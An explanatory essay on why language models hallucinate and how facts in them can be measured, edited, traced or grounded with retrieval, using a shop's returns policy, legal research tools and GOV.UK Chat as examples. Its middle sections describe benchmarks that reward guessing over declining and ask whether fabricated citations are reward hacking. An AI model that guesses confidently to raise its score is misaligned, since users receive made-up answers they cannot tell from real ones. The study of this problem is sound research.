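Suppose the training text holds 100 million questions and answers about birthdays and s is 20%. The lower limit on the error rate is then 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% for a perfectly calibrated model. With one million examples, it falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues state that such a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They leave out these correction terms, which is reasonable for very large collections.

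### Which models can escape

The formula holds for any model, but it limits only those with a small δ. If δ is 0.3 in the birthday example, the lower limit is negative and so excludes nothing. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums, such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If its database entries are correct, it makes no errors, but it is very badly calibrated because it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in the text a base model imitates.

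A knowledge-base chatbot gains reliability by answering fewer questions. Post-training can shift a language model in the same direction by teaching it to decline questions, and it often worsens calibration. The size of this shift in a particular model can't be derived from the theorem, so it has to be measured.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look only at a model's "innovation", the probability it gives to statements that are absent from its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's basic assumptions, they prove that a model with any innovation will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem. The question-and-answer system avoids hallucination because it never produces a new statement. A language model could avoid it in the same way, but only if it were restricted to facts it has already seen,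 which would remove much of the reason for using one.

This result depends heavily on an assumption that Das and Srivastava share with Kalai and Vempala: every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. This is about right for strangers' birthdays but plainly wrong for statements that follow from others. A model trained on the statement that a shop closes on Sundays can correctly generate the statement that it accepts no in-person returns that day, even if nobody has written that down. Kalai and Vempala accept this and find no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic. The 20% therefore applies only to birthdays and facts like them.

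Invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations, are harder to explain with this theory. Authors, libraries and indexes usually mention a publication many times, so few references should appear only once in the training text, and the lower limit on the rate of invented references should be close to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggested that the network might have too little capacity to store all the titles. That may well be right, but it would mean that the network can also get facts wrong that appear often in the training text.

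Some experimental evidence supports the part of the theory about rare facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which changing the novelty of the training set changed the rate of hallucination as predicted.

### Rewards for guessing

Assistants still make up dates after post-training, which the theory of base models does not explain. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how developers test assistants. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point more, on average, than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer.

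*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick o4-mini.

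This shows that the usual scoring can favour the less reliable model, but not how much of the guessing is caused by that scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names two causes, a model's inability to retrieve the fact and its reward for answering anyway, but doesn't separate them empirically. The distinction matters in practice because better scoring could teach a model to decline when it lacks a fact, but wouldn't supply the fact.

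### Errors and disagreements on SimpleQA

The 2026 paper also tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, with default settings and no documents. In a second condition, each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they agreed and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

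| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Declined with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Gemini 3 Pro had by far the highest accuracy, but when it didn't answer correctly, it nearly always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer questions correctly but declined a third of all questions, so it made about as many errors. An operator therefore can't judge from accuracy alone how often a model will give a wrong answer.

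The check also gives a rough measure of consistency. Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer 30% of the questions with the check and 1% without it, so it judged its own answers contradictory on almost three questions in ten. Consistent answers could still be wrong, and about a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's passed the check. Repeating a question catches only the errors that vary from run to run.

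The researchers then gave the models written instructions saying that declining would earn a fixed part of the credit for a correct answer. If declining earns 90%, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. All four models declined more often as the credit rose. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that at 75% and 90% credit, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question. At the 90% setting, more than one in ten of the answers they gave was therefore wrong.

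A more recent model may have the same weakness. According to Live in the Future, a website reporting the result second-hand, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, in April 2026. That was the highest accuracy on the test at the time. When the model did not answer correctly, it apparently gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of declining.

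These figures don't measure how often a shop's chatbot is wrong. SimpleQA's questions cover details such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, and most customers ask easier questions. But historians have written a good deal about Santa Anna, while a small shop's returns policy may appear on a single web page. A model without access to that page is statistically likely to get the policy wrong.

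### Success every time

An average can also hide how failures are spread over repeated runs. Tau-bench, a benchmark in which language models handle simulated customer-service requests, therefore measures pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task.

Suppose two chatbots each complete 90% of their tasks on average. The first always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, so its pass^8 (the average chance of completing a task on all of eight attempts) is 90%. The second has a 10% chance of failing at any task on any attempt, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Running each task once would give both chatbots about the same score. With the first, that run would also show the operator which tasks to hand to a person. With the second, a task that succeeded in the test still has a one-in-ten chance of failing with the next customer.

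## Can facts be read and corrected inside a neural network?

The shop's owner can open the record on returns in her knowledge base, read "30 days" and change it to "60 days". A language model trained on the shop's website may also state the policy correctly, so its weights must hold it in some form. But they contain no entry that she could open. To read a fact in the weights, researchers question the model or measure its internal activity as it runs.

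### Filling in the blank

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested models by turning facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ____", and having each model rank about 21,000 words as candidates for the gap. They counted a fact as known if the right word came first. Their best model was BERT-large, from 2018. The table gives the percentage of facts BERT-large got right, next to the score of a program that always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact.

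| Kind of fact | BERT-large | Most common answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| One subject, one answer (capitals) | 74.5 | 1.8 |
| Many subjects share an answer (the country a place is in) | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| Many subjects, several answers each (diplomatic relations) | 24.3 | 22.0 |
| Birthplaces | 16.1 | 4.6 |
| Birth dates | 1.4 | 1.9 |

BERT-large was good at capitals. It barely beat the program that ignores the subject on facts with several answers, and did worse than that program on birth dates. Petroni and colleagues emphasised a different comparison, with software that builds a knowledge base from text. On the larger of their two collections of facts about people, places and things, BERT-large scored 32.3% and the software scored 33.8%, even though they had given the software sentences known to state the facts.

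Today's models recall far more, but fill-in-the-blank tests have the same weaknesses with any of them. They can miss things a model has learned because of how the prompt is worded. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Obama is a ____ by profession", where "Obama worked as a ____" may get a better answer. The tests also mark some true answers wrong. BERT-large completed "Birds have ____" with "wings", but the answer key had "feathers". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) criticises the scoring for this reason.

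Petroni and colleagues therefore call their scores a lower bound on the factual knowledge in a model. But a correct answer can also overstate that knowledge. They concede that BERT-large may have learned only which names tend to occur together, without learning the fact from any sentence that states it.

To find out how much a model has learned, a researcher can try more wordings of a question and keep the best result. This doesn't help the shop's owner, because her customers choose the wording. If the model answers "30 days" to one wording and "60 days" to another, she has no record that determines which answer the next customer will get.

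### Where is the Space Needle?

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) examined the internals of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Like other transformers, it processes text in a stack of layers and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In each layer, an attention module adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and a feed-forward module adds a result computed from that token's vector alone.

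Their method, causal tracing, finds out which of these vectors a fact depends on. It compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model correctly continues with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the name "Space Needle" before the first layer, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
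3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but reset one vector, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that vector carried information that the answer needs.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Resetting a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, restored 8.7 points. Resetting only the output of a feed-forward module at that token restored up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention module. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later moves those facts to the end of the prompt.

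### Moving it to Paris

To test this idea, they tried to overwrite single facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one feed-forward module. It treats this matrix, W, as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject goes in as the key, and the product Wk comes out as the value, which represents what the model has stored about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

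1. It finds the key. The model reads "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts. ROME records the vector that enters W at the last token of the name and averages the 50 results to get k\*.
2. It chooses a new value. Without touching the weights, ROME searches for a vector v\* that would make the model continue "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" if the module produced it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the edit changes where the tower is and not what it is.
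3. It replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*, so the lookup now returns the new value.

The same formula shows what happens to other subjects. The value for any other key k moves by the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

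(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

If this fraction is 0.1, the other subject gets a tenth of the push towards Paris, and if it is zero, that subject is unaffected. ROME makes the change that gets the lookup to return v\* while disturbing the stored values least overall, but this inevitably also changes what the lookup returns for keys that resemble k\*.

The equation Ŵk\* = v\* is exact, but it guarantees only the result of one lookup, not the reply. The key for "Space Needle" varies with the words before it, and k\* is only an average. The later layers also have to turn the value into the word "Paris", and the algebra does not guarantee that they will.

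### How well the edits hold

Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each replacing a true answer with a false one. They then tested the model on the edited sentence, paraphrases of it, and similar subjects for which the old answer should still hold, such as other buildings in Seattle. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the desired answer was more probable than its rival. Fine-tuning here means training the model further on the new statement.

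| Method | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

When plain fine-tuning taught the model that the Space Needle was in Paris, it also changed the location of many similar subjects to Paris. The limited version of fine-tuning often failed when the wording changed. ROME largely avoided both faults, though the old answer remained more probable than the new one in about one paraphrase in 28. Its score for similar subjects fell by only 2.7 points, but this is a net figure, so the edits may have spoiled more answers than that and accidentally corrected others.

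Editing with ROME did not seem to harm unrelated facts. In a separate test with 10,000 facts, the model's accuracy was 24.2% both before and after editing. Meng and colleagues warn that this test is not sensitive, because damage is most likely among related subjects.

The logical consequences of an edit are a harder problem. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, though they state the same fact. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL also wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a claim that was plausible for someone in medicine but not part of the edit. Meng and colleagues give such guessing as one reason not to use language models as an authoritative source in critical settings. In a knowledge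 base, changing Curie's field would leave his list of discoveries as it was. The two entries might then contradict each other, but the change would not add a false invention.

A later edit can interfere with an earlier one because it shifts the value for every key that overlaps with its own. In general, the lookup therefore returns exactly the intended value only for the latest edit in that matrix. Small side effects also add up. If each edit disturbed one in a thousand of the model's other facts at random, 1,000 edits would disturb about 63% of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Real side effects aren't random, but this illustrates why a good score for single edits doesn't carry over to the chatbot of a shop that changes its prices every week.

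Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a research tool for editing single facts and developed another method for making many edits at once. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes that the later editors MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET also rest on assumptions about how a model stores facts. The paper uses causal tracing to check that these assumptions hold in the small two-layer model on which it tests the editors.

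### An edit that works in the wrong place

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the causal tracing result for a fact does not show which layer is best to edit, so ROME's successful edits don't prove that tracing finds where the model keeps a fact. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, because tracing results averaged over many facts point there. For an individual fact, a strong result at another layer is no reason to edit that layer instead.

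Every layer adds its output to the same running total, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what another has contributed. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact equally well. A successful edit therefore shows that changing the edited layer can override the old answer. The old answer may still be in the network, and an unusual wording of the question may bring it out.

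*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that an auditor can trace an edit made with ROME. The rank-one form of the change can be used to identify the edited layer, and the altered matrix to identify the relation that someone changed, such as the city a building is in. This is useful against tampering, but a knowledge base with a version history would also show who made the change and when.

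### Why a model answers or declines

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to trace whole chains of computation in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because single neurons tend to serve several unrelated purposes, the researchers trained a replacement model in which 30 million artificial units, called features, replace the neurons. Many features stand for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on the way to the reply.

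The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers checked it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento".

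With the same method, they found circuits that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and so determine whether the model answers a factual question or declines. The circuit for declining is active by default. When a question contains a name that appeared often in the training data, features for known entities suppress this circuit, and the model answers. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations occur when this suppression misfires. For example, someone might ask about a shop whose name appeared often in the training data but whose returns policy did not. The name alone could suppress the circuit, and the model would then make up the number of days allowed for returns.

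In separate experiments on another chat model, researchers manipulated this mechanism to make the model refuse questions about familiar entities and invent details about unfamiliar ones. They had found the relevant directions in the base model, so post-training had apparently repurposed an existing signal.

This is the closest anyone has come to explaining when a model will decline, but it covers few cases. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even in these examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic added that understanding the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words took a person a few hours. At three hours each, 10,000 customer messages would take one person working full time about 15 years.

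### Reading words the model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer technique that is much quicker to apply. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed which direction in a layer's vectors makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, averaging the effect over 1,000 prompts. They can then read any vector inside the model as a short list of words the model is likely to produce.

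When the model was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated such swaps on 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, and the answer changed to match the swap in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In most cases, then, the model was using the concept that the lens had found.

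But the model also uses information that the lens doesn't capture. At any moment, about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's vectors. In one experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must still have had access to the language by some other route.

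The lens also covers only single-token concepts, so it could easily miss "store credit". If "refund" appears in the lens while the shop's model is reading a customer's message, the operator learns something about that message, but she can't conclude from the word's absence that the model won't promise a refund.

### Matching a reply to its training text

Another way to audit a reply is to search for its origin in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of what follows it. The system can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which takes only about 40 halvings for a trillion positions. OLMoTrace picks out the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training text, retrieves the documents that contain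 them and ranks these documents by relevance.

Small changes to the wording can make an exact search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. Each new name broke the match, and the short pieces that remained occurred in many other documents.

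A perfect match wouldn't prove where the reply came from either. Suppose the shop's chatbot writes "Returns are accepted within 30 days with a receipt", and the search finds that sentence on another retailer's website. Thousands of shops may use the same sentence, so the model could have learned it from them without ever seeing that page. It might also have learned the 30 days from pages that word the policy differently, which the search wouldn't find. To show that a page caused the reply, someone would have to retrain the model without that page and see whether the reply changed. For a large model, this would be far too expensive to do for every disputed sentence.

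OLMoTrace can show that a sentence appeared in the training text, which is valuable in a dispute over copying. A match does not prove that the model's reply came from that sentence, whereas a stored reply is the exact entry the software sent to the customer. OLMoTrace also requires the complete training text, so outside auditors cannot use it on a model whose developer keeps that text private.

### Thirty days or sixty

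Suppose the shop's model has learned the 30-day return policy, and the owner wants it to tell customers they have 60 days. She can have an engineer edit the weights and then test the model on a few hundred questions about returns. If the edit went well, most of the answers will change. For an answer that still gives 30 days, the Jacobian lens or an attribution graph may show which concepts led to it, and a search of the training text may find old copies of the policy.

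None of these methods can assure her that no customer will hear "30 days" again. Each probe, trace and graph covers only the prompts that someone has tried, and the one exact equation, Ŵk\* = v\*, determines only a vector in the middle of the network, not the reply. For now, the weights are a poor place to keep a fact that changes or that the shop must get right. She will do better to keep the policy in a document or database that is supplied to the model, where she can at least read and correct what it has been given.

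## Does a language model stay within the documents it is given?

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the shop's owner keeps her returns policy in a file she can correct, and a program adds it to the model's input when a customer asks about returns. The model computes its token probabilities from that input, so replies that agree with the policy become far more likely, but other replies remain possible.

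### From a policy page to a reply

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services such as tax, benefits and visas. It is a RAG system, and its operator has published much of the design, notably in the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The shop's chatbot would go through the same five steps:

1. Software splits the documents into short passages, called chunks. An early version of GOV.UK Chat worked with whole pages and sometimes couldn't answer because a page was too long, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The current version splits pages into sections and keeps the headings above each one, so that a paragraph beginning "You cannot claim if" still shows which benefit it is about.
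2. A neural network called an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, and the program stores these vectors in an index. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. An official record from October 2025, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, puts the index at roughly 700,000 chunks from about 100,000 pages. Whenever someone publishes or updates a page, the publishing software sends the new text to the index.
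3. The embedding model turns the user's question into a vector too, and the program retrieves the chunks whose vectors are closest to it. If q is the question's vector and d a chunk's, a common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity, (q · d) / (|q| |d|). It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. GOV.UK Chat then adjusts the ranking by type of document, to favour more current and relevant guidance.
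4. The program builds the prompt, a single text that contains the operator's instructions, the retrieved chunks and the question. GOV.UK Chat's instructions tell the model to answer only from the supplied guidance and to ignore what it learned in training.
5. The model generates the reply. In GOV.UK Chat, a language model then checks the reply's tone and quality and whether it gives advice, which the service is not supposed to do. Replies that pass go to the user with links to the pages behind them.

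### Sixty days, four wrong answers

Suppose the shop extended its return period in January, and the policy now reads "Returns are accepted within 60 days with a receipt". A customer who bought a coat 40 days ago asks whether she can return it. She can, but any of the five steps could lead to a different answer.

The program may fail to retrieve the returns policy. If a customer writes about her coat, "The lining has come apart and I've only had it since last month", the closest chunks may be about repairs and washing. A cautious model will reply that it has no information, but another may give a policy typical of other shops. Splitting the policy into chunks can cause a less obvious failure. If the next paragraph of the policy excludes sale items and is in a separate chunk, the program may retrieve only the general rule. The reply can then agree with the supplied text and still be wrong about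 a coat bought in the sale.

The program may retrieve last year's policy. If an old leaflet that says 30 days is still in the folder, it will match the question about as well as the new page does, because the program compares meanings, not dates. The model then repeats the leaflet accurately, and its reply turns the customer away. The owner can prevent this by deleting the leaflet, which is much easier than removing the 30-day figure from a model's weights.

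The model may receive the right policy and still say 30 days, because that was the usual figure in its training text. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe the same risk in law in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of RAG products for lawyers. A general rule may appear in far more training text than the special rule that overrides it, and the model may follow its training instead of the retrieved text. They do not measure how often this happens. Instructing the model to ignore its training can help, but the model cannot set its weights aside, because it needs them to read the policy.

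The model may add an exception that the policy lacks, such as "If you have lost the receipt, a bank statement will do", which is plausible because many shops allow it. It can also drop a condition and write only "Yes, you have 60 days", which is harder to notice because the 60 days are in the policy. Or it can contradict the supplied text, as the travel assistant in Kartáč, Lango and Dušek's experiment did when it gave the time of sunset.

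These failures look similar to the customer but need different repairs. If the program logs the retrieved chunks with every reply, the operator can see whether the policy reached the model. If it didn't, she has to work on the documents or the search; otherwise the fault lies in the generation step. The errors also accumulate. If the search finds the right chunk for 95% of questions and the model reports it properly 95% of the time, about 90% of customers get a properly sourced answer (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90).

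### Two hundred questions for legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested three RAG products in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis had advertised Lexis+ AI as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which sells the other two, had said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general legal research questions, including some from preparation for the bar exam. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or the date, for instance when a court had overturned an earlier case. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct.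 The researchers pasted each question into each product by hand and scored the answers themselves. They also gave GPT-4 the questions without any documents.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. An accurate answer is correct and refers to valid sources for its main claims. An incomplete answer either doesn't address the question or is correct but cites nothing. The table gives rounded percentages of all questions. The paper gives Westlaw's accuracy as 41% in one place and 42% in another.

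| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | about 17 |

Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it so often gave no complete answer. Among complete answers, the hallucinated share is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 across all the questions. A fourth person scored 48 of the answers without seeing the first scores and agreed with them 85% of the time. Small differences between products therefore mean little, but the gap between 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw is too large to be explained by scoring differences. Length may explain part of this gap, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+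 AI 219, and a longer answer has more statements that can be false.

These rates do not show how often a model departed from the text it received. Magesh and colleagues judged answers against current law, so they counted a faithful report of an overruled case as a hallucination. Their examples include both kinds of error. Westlaw's product attributed a nonexistent paragraph to the federal bankruptcy rules. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on sleeping on state land as valid and cited the judgment that had struck it down. The model had the right document but took the description of the law from it and left out the ruling. In another example, Westlaw's product reported a promise by the defendant as the court's decision.

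The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's product, because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes and that Westlaw's product was the right tool for that. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access, and they found that Westlaw's product hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

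Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, replied that the product was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suspected that the study included types of questions that customers rarely ask. This is a fair criticism of the 52 questions that contained a false assumption or asked for a simple fact. But the products also did badly on general research questions, and Dahn published neither his questions nor his definition of accuracy, so an outsider can't tell how much each contributes to the difference between his figure and the study's.

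LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. It had released a new version of its platform in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing Lexis+ AI. The researchers' results are good evidence about the products on sale that spring, but weak evidence about today's, which run on later models.

### GOV.UK Chat in public use

More recent figures come from GOV.UK Chat, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in the version that the public tested in 2025. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions in two pilots, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest. Experts and automated tools rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content, and many of the answers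 that failed addressed only part of the question. So one in ten of the latest answers was inadequate in some way, but probably fewer contained a false statement.

The 90% is a rate for factual accuracy, which requires every fact in a response to agree with GOV.UK as a whole. The Government Digital Service separately evaluates groundedness, which requires a response to follow the retrieved content strictly. The accuracy rate doesn't show how closely the model kept to its documents, because an answer drawn from its training may be accurate, and an answer taken faithfully from the wrong page is inaccurate. The service has not published a rate for groundedness.

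GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure refers only to the answers it gave, then of every 100 such questions, about 79 received an accurate answer, nine an inaccurate one and 12 none. The Government Digital Service had raised the answer rate by letting the chatbot ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. This helps the search as well as the user, because a vague question has no clear nearest chunk.

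The chatbot became available in the GOV.UK app in March 2026 and officially launched in May. In the weeks before the launch, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that it performed at the same level as in the latest pilot. If it answered 15,000 questions with 90% accuracy, about 1,500 of the answers would be inadequate.

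The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to the public, asked GOV.UK Chat common tax questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot correctly told someone with £5,000 in bank interest that this was below the £10,000 at which savings income alone requires a tax return. But it told another user that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. The tax office generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due.

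Another LITRG question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to pay back the winter fuel payment. The chatbot began with a plain "No". The rule uses a total income threshold of £35,000, so the answer was right only for someone with little other income. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking this and linked to the correct page. LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the official one.

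Dan Neidle, who runs the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked a new government AI chatbot whether a pay rise from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the chatbot told him he would still be eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit, when it has a limit of £100,000.

An outsider cannot tell whether the search missed the page with the limit or the model misread it. The Government Digital Service keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months, so its staff may be able to find out. Repairing the fault is harder. The developers of the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa rewrote bad replies when they found them, but GOV.UK Chat has no stored replies to rewrite. The Government Digital Service also rules out fixes aimed at single questions because the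 chatbot covers too many subjects, so each change has to improve answers in general, and staff then have to test whether it made any answers worse.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

RAG usually searches once, using the user's question, and the model then writes the reply. *WikiChat* (2023) presents a chatbot that checks its reply against Wikipedia before the user sees it. The model drafts a reply, and the system splits the draft into separate claims. It searches for passages about each claim, checks the claim against them and rewrites the reply to keep what the passages support.

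For the coat, the draft might read "You can return it within 60 days with a receipt. If you have lost the receipt, a bank statement will do. We refund you within five working days." The draft makes three claims. The system finds the shop's policy, which supports the first claim, and keeps it. It finds nothing about bank statements or how long a refund takes, so it drops the other two. The customer receives a shorter reply that contains only what the shop has said.

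Searching with claims can also find passages that searching with the question would miss. "The lining has come apart" has little in common with the returns policy, but the draft sentence "You can return it within 60 days" closely resembles it. Even a wrong draft, such as "You can return it within 30 days", would lead to the same policy, and the check would then reveal the mistake.

How much the method helps depends on the check. A stricter check removes more unsupported claims, but it also removes more supported ones. Suppose 20% of drafts contain one unsupported claim and the check catches 90% of these claims. Unsupported claims then remain in 2% of replies. But if the check also wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, a reply with three supported claims loses at least one of them about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14).

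The rewriting step is another weak point, because a language model that combines the surviving claims into fluent text can add a new, unchecked claim. A second check would catch some of these. But a check by another language model is not a guarantee unless the operator adds a formal proof or a statistical bound on that model's errors. Checking against Wikipedia also won't catch a false claim if Wikipedia contains the same error.

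### What a link under the reply proves

Many RAG systems attach citations so that users can check the answer. A citation can have three properties that are easy to confuse: the cited passage exists, it supports the claim, and the model used it to write the claim.

Software can eliminate invented references by checking that every cited chunk exists. The program has a list of the chunks it retrieved, so it can delete any citation that is not on that list.

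LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free linked citations covers little more than whether the link works. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told Artificial Lawyer that the link means a user can open and review the reference. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it answered with a working link to a real case that a different judge had decided. They point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling on school segregation, after every question would also be free of hallucinations in this sense.

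To check whether a passage supports a claim, someone has to compare the two. A person can do this reliably for a returns policy, but needs training and time for a court judgment. To check many claims, researchers use natural language inference models, neural networks trained to estimate whether one text implies another. An operator can block every reply that such a model flags as unsupported, but some unsupported claims will still get through. Software can guarantee that a passage supports a reply only in special cases, such as when the reply is an exact quotation, and even then the quoted passage may be out of date.

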